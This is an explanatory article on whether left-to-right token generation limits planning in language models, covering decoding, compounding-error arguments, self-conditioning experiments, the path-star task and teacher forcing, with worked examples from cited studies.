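# Planning and reasoning with token-by-token generation: its limits, and frameworks that call a model many times

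## How a language model writes, and what planning requires

A large language model is a neural network that produces text from left to right, one small piece at a time. The GPT, Claude and Llama families all work this way. Each new piece depends on everything before it, which is called autoregressive generation, and the model cannot change what it has already written. Critics suspect that this makes such models poor at planning, since a plan's success often depends on its first step. *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), a study of ChatGPT as a policy adviser, described these models as "forward-only" and suggested that this might cause some of their most glaring limitations. It also cited the line "autoregressive LLMs are doomed" from a presentation by the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

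That slogan can mean several things, and evidence against one meaning may not count against another. Telling these meanings apart requires some detail about how a language model writes.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most models get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give the example of the string "abcababc", in which the most common pair is "ab". Replacing "ab" with "d" gives "dcddc", and replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede", which reduces eight characters to three tokens. On real text, the method starts with about a hundred distinct characters and ends with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most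 common words are a single token.

To produce a token, the network runs every token so far through its layers once, in what is called a forward pass. The pass ends in a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the model picks "all", that word is added to the text and the network runs again on the longer text. In this basic form, a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes.

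Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

xᵢ is the i-th token, and the bar means "given". The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts, including one in which every text is a flawless plan. It therefore doesn't rule out planning, though complaints about planning often target it. The probability of a first token already accounts for everything that could follow it. If a network had every factor exactly right, drawing one token after another would produce each whole text with the correct probability. Any trouble must come from how well a real network estimates the factors or from the rule that picks the tokens.

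### Picking a token

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token ("all", in the example). Jurafsky and Martin note that it tends to produce generic and repetitive text. The usual practice is to sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax, controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

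Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and another 0.4, but the best continuation of the first has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of the second 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and ends with a text of probability 0.18 at best, although the second opening leads to one of probability 0.36. Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens.

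Beam search is a compromise that keeps several beginnings at once, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the K most probable results for the next round (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, 2024). With K = 2, both openings above survive the first round and the better text wins. Ordinary decoding comes no closer than this to comparing alternatives, but beam search compares them by probability, and a probable text is not necessarily good. Welleck and colleagues report that in machine translation, a very large K made the output worse by favouring short sentences, and an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty one.

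In both greedy decoding and sampling, each chosen token becomes fixed input for all later tokens. The model can write a correction, such as "wait, that is wrong", and redo the step, but the faulty step stays in the text, and later tokens depend on both it and the correction.

### Chains of thought, reasoning models and calls

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that just asking a model to think "step by step" made it much better at problems with several steps. The model still generates text the same way, and the steps and the answer come out as one continuous text. But each step adds more forward passes, and it adds an intermediate result to the text that later passes can read.

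A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero.

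For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. Simple rules checked the final answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or running code against test cases, and added a reward for following a set format. Nobody graded the reasoning. The training signal for each attempt was its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and all follow the format, a right attempt gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

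As training went on, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer, and it more often checked its steps and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" jumped. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. Like any other language model, R1-Zero writes one token at a time and cannot erase what it has written. But its reward depended on a complete answer, so predicting the next token is only part of how a reasoning model is trained.

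Such models are now the usual choice for hard tasks. In its developer guide for GPT-6.2 Astra and related models, OpenAI says that a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and that this reasoning helps the model plan and inspect alternatives. OpenAI is describing its own product, so its statement is weak evidence about planning.

A call is one request to a model, with its own prompt and output, however long the model's reasoning runs. A program that makes many calls and decides what to keep, discard or combine is a multi-call framework. Welleck and colleagues sketch one for proving a theorem. It asks the model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then makes an eleventh call that shows the model all ten and asks which is best.

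Each call starts from whatever the program supplies, which may not include the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave that reasoning out by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it. Because the program chooses what to supply, it can keep a rejected attempt from influencing what the model writes next by leaving it out of the prompt, which isn't possible within a single stretch of writing.

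### What planning demands

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which put a model inside a search program, argued that left-to-right writing lacks what planning needs. A planner has to keep several options open instead of taking the first, judge which are promising by looking ahead to where each might lead, and backtrack when one fails, which means returning to an earlier point and trying another.

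Yao and colleagues took this list from work that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s, when Newell and Simon wrote their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). On their account, solving a problem means searching a tree. Each node is a state, meaning the problem together with the steps taken so far. The branches are the possible next steps, and rules of thumb help to choose among them.

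A puzzle called the Game of 24 shows why a planner might need all this. The player gets four numbers and must make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution runs as follows:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

There are six ways to choose two numbers out of four. Each pair allows six moves (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients), because order matters in subtraction and division (13 − 9 is not 9 − 13). That makes 36 first moves. The three numbers left form three pairs, which allow 18 moves, and the last two numbers allow 6. There are therefore 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to play, many of them the same expression worked out in a different order.

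Only seven of the 36 first moves leave 24 within reach. They are 9 + 10 and the differences, taken in either order, between 4 and 10, 9 and 13, and 10 and 13. The other 29 lose the game, though nothing about them looks wrong. A player who opens with 4 + 9 = 13 can do every calculation correctly and still cannot win. Even after the good opening 13 − 9 = 4, only two of the 18 second moves work, which are subtracting either of the two 4s from 10.

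To avoid a losing first move, a player who doesn't already know a solution has to check the numbers it leaves. Sometimes a glance is enough. Yao and colleagues give the examples of 5, 5 and 14, which add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3, which are too small to reach it. An evaluator is whatever makes these judgments, whether a person, a program or the language model itself, and it may be wrong.

A player who remembers the puzzle can write (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) without searching. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of planning, unless there is reason to think the solver had not seen the problem, or one much like it, before.

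Yao and colleagues also drew on "dual process" theories of human psychology, which distinguish a fast, automatic mode of thought, System 1, from a slow, deliberate one, System 2. They found a language model's token-by-token choices "reminiscent" of System 1. This comparison motivated their program, which adds a search procedure to serve as the model's System 2. The theories describe people, so the resemblance is not evidence about what happens inside a network or what a long chain of thought can do.

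### Four claims in one

"Next-token prediction cannot plan" may stand for any of these:

1. The model cannot represent a plan. When it writes "13 − 9", nothing in its internal activations corresponds to the subtraction and the multiplication still to come.
2. The model cannot carry a plan out. Every token becomes fixed input, so an early slip spoils the rest, and a long answer offers many chances to slip.
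3. Training cannot teach it to plan. Ordinary training shows the model the correct earlier tokens at every position (a practice called teacher forcing), so it may never have to learn how to find a good first step for itself.
4. One forward pass is too short to plan in. A network has a fixed number of layers, and comparing thousands of lines of play may take more computation than they can do before the first token is due.

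Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A network might contain a good plan and still make an arithmetic error in the fourth line. If the fault lies in training, different training might fix it without changing how the model writes. A limit on one forward pass does not determine what ten thousand passes can do when each uses the results of those before it. Welleck and colleagues likewise list error accumulation and limited computational capacity as separate weaknesses, though they think programs that call a model many times may help with both.

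The claims also call for different evidence. Researchers need to examine a model's activations to tell whether a plan exists before the model writes it down; puzzle scores aren't enough. Whether errors accumulate depends on how often the model makes and corrects them, which researchers can count in the text.

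## Early commitment and accumulating errors

Critics give two reasons why a model with a good plan might still fail to carry it out. One bad choice near the start can determine the outcome, and even a small chance of error at each step can make a long answer almost certain to contain a mistake. Both problems arise while the model is answering, whatever it learned in training.

### What the chain rule leaves open

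The most tempting reply to the critics is the chain-rule defence, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. According to this defence, next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts, so writing left to right doesn't rule out any kind of text, even one that took a lot of foresight to write.

But the chain rule guarantees only that the right probabilities exist. It doesn't provide a way to compute them, and a network still has to get them right. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a perfect predictor of correct solutions must give zero probability to the opening "4 + 9", because it can't lead to 24.

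A model's single most probable text can be hard to find even when its next-token probabilities are quick to compute. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a language model. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of values to m true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. The model first writes m random bits, which stand for an assignment. If the assignment makes the formula true, the text ends there. If not, the model adds one more token, picked evenly from two, and then stops. With three variables, each text that makes the formula true has probability 1/8 and every other text has probability 1/16. The puzzle therefore has a solution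 exactly when the most probable text ends after the third bit, so finding that text would settle the puzzle. Yet each next-token probability is easy to compute, because it requires checking just one assignment.

The same construction also covers requirements on form. Generating texts of exactly a given length, with the right probabilities, requires the total probability of all texts of that length. In the disguised puzzle this total is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, and counting solutions is at least as hard as finding one. Exact length is a special case of an exact syllable count, in which every token has one syllable, and Pachet and Roy place rhyme among the same global constraints. A required opening needs no such calculation because the model starts from it, but a required ending requires calculating, at every token, how likely the rest of the text is to reach that ending. Pachet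 and Roy connect this difficulty with the familiar case of verse that misses its metre by one syllable.

These worst-case results concern models built to hide a logic puzzle, and they do not show that ordinary verse or an ordinary travel plan is that hard. They apply to every method, including search programs that make thousands of calls to a model. They also concern constraints imposed on a fixed model from outside. When a user types "write a line of twelve syllables", the constraint is part of the prompt, and training can teach a model to respond to it. The theorems therefore show that good text can be hard to find even though the chain rule holds, but they leave open how well a trained network handles the requests it actually gets.

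### Losing on the first move

The best-known evidence for early commitment comes from the Game of 24. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred fairly hard games, with a prompt containing five worked examples that each reached a solution in three equations. They sampled a hundred chains of thought per game, and 4% were right. About 60% of the chains had already failed by the end of the first step, after only three words, such as "4 + 9". A step counted as a failure if it was invalid or left numbers that cannot make 24. The same model solved 74% of the games when run inside their search program.

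Roughly 60% of GPT-4's chains failed at the first move, 36% made a sound first move but went wrong afterwards, and 4% succeeded. Bad first moves therefore account for most of the failures, but GPT-4 also failed in about nine in ten of the chains that started well. The rate of bad first moves isn't simply a measure of carelessness, because sound first moves can be scarce. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first move picked at random loses 81% of the time, though the share varies between games.

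The prompt matters here too, because its examples showed three equations and an answer, with no false starts, and GPT-4 followed the pattern. A model cannot erase a token, but it is not bound by its first three words if it has room to try a move, see that it fails and write down another. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight reasoning models (ones that anybody can download) on 653 of the 1,362 games in the collection that Yao and colleagues drew from, choosing games that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes missed. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, was right 76% of the time, writing left to right with no search program around it. The two sets of games differ, so the comparison with GPT-4's 4% is not exact, but the gap is far too large for the choice of games to explain.

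### The compounding formula

The argument about accumulating slips needs no puzzle. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that each has the same probability e of being wrong whatever came before, and that one wrong token ruins the answer. The first token is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and the whole answer with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ᴸ

With e = 0.01 and L = 200, this gives 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A model that is right 99% of the time at each token would fail on about seven out of eight 200-token answers. At 1,000 tokens, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

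Bachmann and Nagarajan credit the argument to LeCun and, in a different form, to earlier work by Kääriäinen (2006) and by Ross and Bagnell (2010). Part of that earlier work dealt with imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. After one mistake, such a program may face a situation the expert never faced, and so have no example to copy. LeCun's version is the basis for his "doomed" slogan, which he showed on a slide at a debate at New York University in March 2023.

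The formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success drops to one half. If p is the accuracy at each step, that length is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy and 693 for one with 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, hardly visible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

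Either reading is useful only to the extent that three assumptions hold: errors occur independently and at a constant rate, only one answer is acceptable, and errors are never corrected.

**A constant, independent error rate.** In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that some tokens are riskier than others. A few key tokens carry the facts and the logic, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. They propose one error rate for the k key tokens and a much lower one for the others. This distinction alone doesn't make long answers more reliable. If a 200-token answer contains two errors on average, and 18 key tokens account for all of them, each key token has a one in nine chance of being wrong. The whole answer is then right with probability 0.12, slightly less than the 0.13 when the same errors are spread evenly over all 200 tokens. To avoid exponential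 decay, k has to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but this doesn't settle the question, because a steady 9% would still produce exponential decay.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the compounding formula on three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and moving the discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula did not fit the results well. Their explanation is that a network applies the same slightly faulty weights at every position, so its errors are correlated and build up until they cross a threshold and the network outputs a wrong token.

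Their replacement formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible ways to go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. With correlated errors, accuracy therefore stays high on short tasks and then falls steeply, and at some lengths it is lower than LeCun's formula would predict. The new formula fitted most of the tasks, but it deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one.

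Bachmann and Nagarajan state the formula for responses that must match a single correct text token by token. Long addition is like that, but most writing isn't. A proof can begin in many ways, and even the game with 4, 9, 10 and 13 allows seven sound first moves. When many answers are acceptable, e should be the probability of a token that leaves no acceptable continuation. Such tokens are much rarer than tokens that differ from some reference answer.

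The argument that errors compound also assumes that the model never repairs them. If a model can write "wait" and redo a step, as R1-Zero learned to do, few wrong tokens ruin the answer. Suppose errors still occur at 1% of tokens, but the model notices and fixes nine in ten of them. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.1%, and the chance of a correct 200-token answer rises from 13% to 82%. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a program around the model could check for errors, back up and try again, so compounding errors would at most show that a model fails to execute a plan it has learned. They worry more that a model may fail to learn the plan, which is a separate dispute about training.

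Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, still treat a model's inability to erase what it has written as the central defect. They use a form of reinforcement learning that divides the text into segments, deletes any segment in which the model's probabilities suggest unusual uncertainty, and has the model write it again. On the 2025 AIME contest, four reinforcement learning methods without erasing raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 21.5% to between 39% and 41%, and the method with erasing raised it to 44.8%. As a rough estimate, then, most of the gain came without erasing. Erasing might help more with a better trigger than uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong.

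### When earlier mistakes breed new ones

The calculation about repair assumed that each error has an independent chance of being corrected. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple addition task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a hundred five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, adds their values to a running total and reports the result. If the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct total is 57. The task tests only execution, because the words determine which values to add and the dictionary provides those values.

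Sinha and colleagues first had Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 3 models answer directly, one word per turn, without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Part of this decline is ordinary compounding. But they also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns, although an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong by this measure.

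Accuracy could fall because the conversation grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length does some harm, but it fell further when the history contained more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Much of a model's training rewards it for continuing a text in the same way it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely.

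Larger models, with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they too got worse as the injected error rate rose. Step-by-step prompting did not help Gemma 3 either. But when Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes, which their experiment doesn't separate: reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation, and the program removed the reasoning of earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

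Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. When given all the words at once, no model that answered directly could handle more than six at the required 80% accuracy. With reasoning, DeepSeek R1 handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Sums are a lenient test, because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. A harder version with chains of matrix multiplications, which probably does not allow that shortcut, showed a similar pattern, and without reasoning the models could not multiply even two matrices.

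The evidence is weaker for realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, as when an agent kept rewording the same useless search. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

### Later tests

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by Serval (2026), suggests that a single error rate hides differences between tasks. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Over 20 runs, the count was never wrong, and errors in the additions stayed roughly level. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats now lay 150 or 300 steps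 back.

Serval then added 10 to one count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value and never returned to the true one. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark each later step correct, since each adds one to the previous number. The compounding formula assumes this failure to repair errors, and the failure occurred in a task the model otherwise did perfectly. A reminder of the true count before every message returned the model to the correct count within two steps. These results come from one small model without reasoning.

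Reasoning models are probably not immune to earlier errors. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven of them on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, first giving only the problem, then adding one or two wrong solutions and an instruction to check each before answering. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics, and some lost far more. On the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong solution and to 25% with two. The strongest models lost little. On problems from the 2025 AIME, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On another contest, GPT-5's score didn't drop at all.

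Cheng and colleagues represented each Game of 24 answer as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written from scratch were, so the models were reusing parts of its structure. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

Both experiments tested Qwen3 models, which overcame their earlier mistakes in only one, probably because of what the history contained. A model can ignore a wrong total from an earlier turn, since it has little bearing on how to look up the next word and add its value. But when the history contains a wrong solution to the same problem, the model has to read it to check it, and the solution suggests an approach.

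Models also copy earlier mistakes when answering multiple-choice questions. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered graduate-level science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. When one of the three wrong options has been shown, choosing among them at random would repeat it a third of the time. The models also grew more confident after seeing answers in the context, including incorrect ones.

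Deleting old turns may reduce the harm from recorded mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 kept the running sum correct for more turns when it saw only the most recent ones. The only earlier information that task needs is the last total. But when an agent books rooms or edits a database, its changes remain after the record is deleted, and the record of a mistake may be the only sign that something needs undoing.

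Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over and was scored on the share of the next few entries that ended up right. A truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, against 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The share fell from 50% to 44% when the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. Both edits showed the model the correct value, but in the rewritten history it appeared to have been entered already.

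## Whether next-token training can teach planning

The compounding argument assumes that a model has learned which token should come next and only occasionally gets it wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan question this. They argue that on some tasks the usual training method leaves a model unable to predict the first token of the answer, even with plenty of examples, and they built a puzzle in which this happens.

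The method is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct tokens before it. For an answer with tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, training adjusts the network to maximise

log p(r₁ | problem) + log p(r₂ | problem, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | problem, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

During training, the model's input contains the correct earlier tokens instead of its own guesses. If it gets r₁ wrong, it still receives the right r₁ before it has to predict r₂. An early mistake therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the example, and the hardware can process all positions at once. But Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the correct earlier tokens can reveal too much about the tokens that follow.

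### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and d arms of equal length leading away from it, which never meet. Here is a small one with two arms, starting from node 12:

- 12 → 7 → 3 → 9
- 12 → 5 → 8 → 1

The prompt lists the six links in random order (3→9, 12→5, 7→3, 8→1, 12→7, 5→8), then gives the start, 12, and the goal, 9. The model has to write the arm that leads to the goal, which is 12, 7, 3, 9. The labels are random and change from graph to graph, so the model can't tell from the numbers 7 and 5 alone which is the right first step.

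A solver could follow each arm outwards to see where it ends, but working backwards is easier. The only link ending in 9 comes from 3, and the only link ending in 3 comes from 7, which is attached to the start.

Teacher forcing gives the model an even easier way to predict most of the answer. When the model has to predict 3, its input already contains the correct 7, so it can look up the one link that begins with 7. It can find 9 in the same way once it has 3. The model can do these lookups without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

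The lookup can't produce the 7, because two links leave node 12. To predict the 7, the network has to trace the path back from 9 within its layers before writing anything. The later tokens of the answer spell out the path, so they could have helped the network learn to do this. But once the cheat predicts those tokens perfectly, only the first step still produces any error to learn from.

That single token provides little training signal, because a network that performs all but one of the backward steps correctly still ends up at an arbitrary node and gets no credit for the correct steps. If each of five steps has ten candidate operations, the network has 10⁵ combinations to search, and only one of them works. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the path-star task could be easier because every backward step is the same operation, so a network biased toward repeating a single operation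 would have only ten options to try.

### Guessing at the fork

Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training graphs for each combination of number of arms and arm length, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. They trained two models from scratch, a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) and a recurrent model called Mamba. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

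With up to ten arms, the networks fitted their training graphs but did no better than chance on new ones. Accuracy on new graphs was about 49% with two arms, 19% to 20% with five and 8% to 10% with ten, or roughly 1/d for d arms. Mamba failed in the same way as the transformers, so the transformer architecture alone can't explain the result.

Two changes to the training separate the possible causes. In the first, the network learned to write the path in reverse, from goal to start. In the second, which they call teacherless training, a dummy symbol replaced the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large gave these results, with arm lengths that count the start node:

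| Graph | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Correct prefix hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The reversed task removes the need to look ahead, and its results show that the network can learn to follow links backwards. Teacherless training, which hides the prefix, removes the cheat but keeps the original order. With it, GPT-2 Large learned the first step on three of these five graphs. It got the later nodes right first, which suggests that it learned to work backwards without being given the reversed order. But teacherless training is hard, and the two networks trained from scratch failed on every graph, except that the small transformer solved the smallest one.

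Further tests support the cheat explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started the networks on a randomly chosen arm, the networks followed it to its end at least 96% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal. Accumulating errors played little part, since a network given the correct first node almost always completed the path, even one 40 nodes long. GPT-2 Large also failed when trained to predict only the first node, with 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms, the same as guessing. This suggests that the first node is just as hard to learn without the cheat, and that the cheat removes the help that the rest of the answer could have given in learning it.

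### What retrying can add

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a program that checks for errors and retries cannot recover a plan the model never learned. Their networks chose among the d arms at the fork as if at random, regardless of where the goal was. So drawing more samples, or ranking the arms by the model's own probabilities, gives no information about which arm leads to the goal.

A program with a reliable check could still solve the path-star task, because the networks follow any arm faithfully and checking whether an arm ends at the goal is easy. With five arms, 20 random attempts would include the right one 98.8% of the time. The foresight would then come from the search, and the model would only read off the links. So few attempts are enough only because the task has a single fork. With 20 forks in a row and two branches at each, random guessing would succeed about once in a million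 attempts.

Letting the model write before it answers is more promising. If its chain of thought traces 9, 3, 7, 12, the model can copy the first step of the answer from that trace, and the reversed-path results show that networks easily learn to write such a trace from examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this remedy for tasks where somebody can supply the intermediate steps, though they don't see how to supply them for something like a novel.

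They are more doubtful about reinforcement learning, because a model that gives the right plan almost no probability will rarely produce it and be rewarded. R1-Zero's later success is consistent with this, since the model could already solve some AIME problems before reinforcement learning and so had right answers to be rewarded for.

### Is next-token prediction to blame?

In two papers, the computer scientist Arvid Frydenlund accepts the experimental result but disputes what it implies about next-token prediction. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure with two million training graphs and looked for other causes. One was shuffling the links, which destroys all information about the arms except the individual links. Another was overfitting. There are so many possible graphs that a network is rarely trained on the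 same one with two different goals, and it can learn accidental patterns.

Adding copies of each graph with different goals did not enable GPT-style models to solve the task when the links were fully shuffled. It sometimes worked for an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole prompt in both directions and another writes the answer from left to right. On graphs with three arms, 45% of its training runs succeeded in the best setting, using teacher forcing. Frydenlund also proved that a GPT-style transformer can represent a solution, so the remaining difficulty is learning one.

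GPT-style models then learned the task in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, in which Frydenlund (2025) trained small ones on a constant supply of new graphs. The original version still defeated them, even with only nine nodes. But several small changes made it learnable without abandoning next-token prediction:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens at random
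- picking the goal from anywhere along an arm, not just its end
- mixing arms of different lengths in the training data
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

According to Frydenlund, each change works because it supplies easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is one link beyond the first step, the network needs to go back only one link. From there it can learn to go back two, then three. Moving the goal doesn't block the cheat, yet the network still learns, so the cheat alone can't make the task unlearnable. Frydenlund argues that the network fails to learn the original task because it offers only the hard version and a trivial lookup, with nothing of intermediate difficulty.

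Another of Frydenlund's experiments raises the question of whether the task tests planning. Before answering, the models had to write a list pairing each arm's first node with its last. They learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to order them, but in 76 of 80 runs they did not learn to match the two ends of an arm. Matching them only requires following a chain of links, with no choices to make. Frydenlund concludes that reconstructing an arm from shuffled links is the hard part, and warns against using graph puzzles as a stand-in for search in general.

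These results refute the strong claim that teacher forcing cannot teach this kind of lookahead to a left-to-right model, but they don't show that it teaches lookahead well. All of Frydenlund's fixes stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and some were fragile. When the goal was picked from anywhere along the arm, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded under settings close to the original ones, which included a fixed set of training graphs.

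Larger pretrained models also do better, although ordinary training still fails on harder graphs. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, solved every test graph with two or five arms of five nodes. The one-billion version stayed at chance on both. But the larger model scored 5% with 20 arms and 50% with two arms of ten nodes, both at chance. Its success on the easier graphs may be due to its size or its pretraining data, and Bachmann and Nagarajan had named relevant pretraining as a possible exception.

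The path-star graph is best understood as a test designed to be difficult for next-token learning. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a minimal adversarial example for such learning, and *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses similar graphs to measure how many steps networks can plan internally. It is unknown how often ordinary text poses the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction does. In their example, a friend turns on the hero early in a story and later proves to be a double agent. The writer must have the explanation in mind before writing the betrayal, but a model under teacher forcing can predict the explanation from the betrayal already in its input. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text.

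### Predicting several tokens at once

If later tokens teach the model little because it sees the correct answer up to that point, one remedy is to make it predict them sooner. In multi-token prediction, the network has several output layers, or heads. After reading the same text, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. Training averages the heads' errors. The trained model usually generates text using only the first head, so the extra predictions are there to shape what the network learns.

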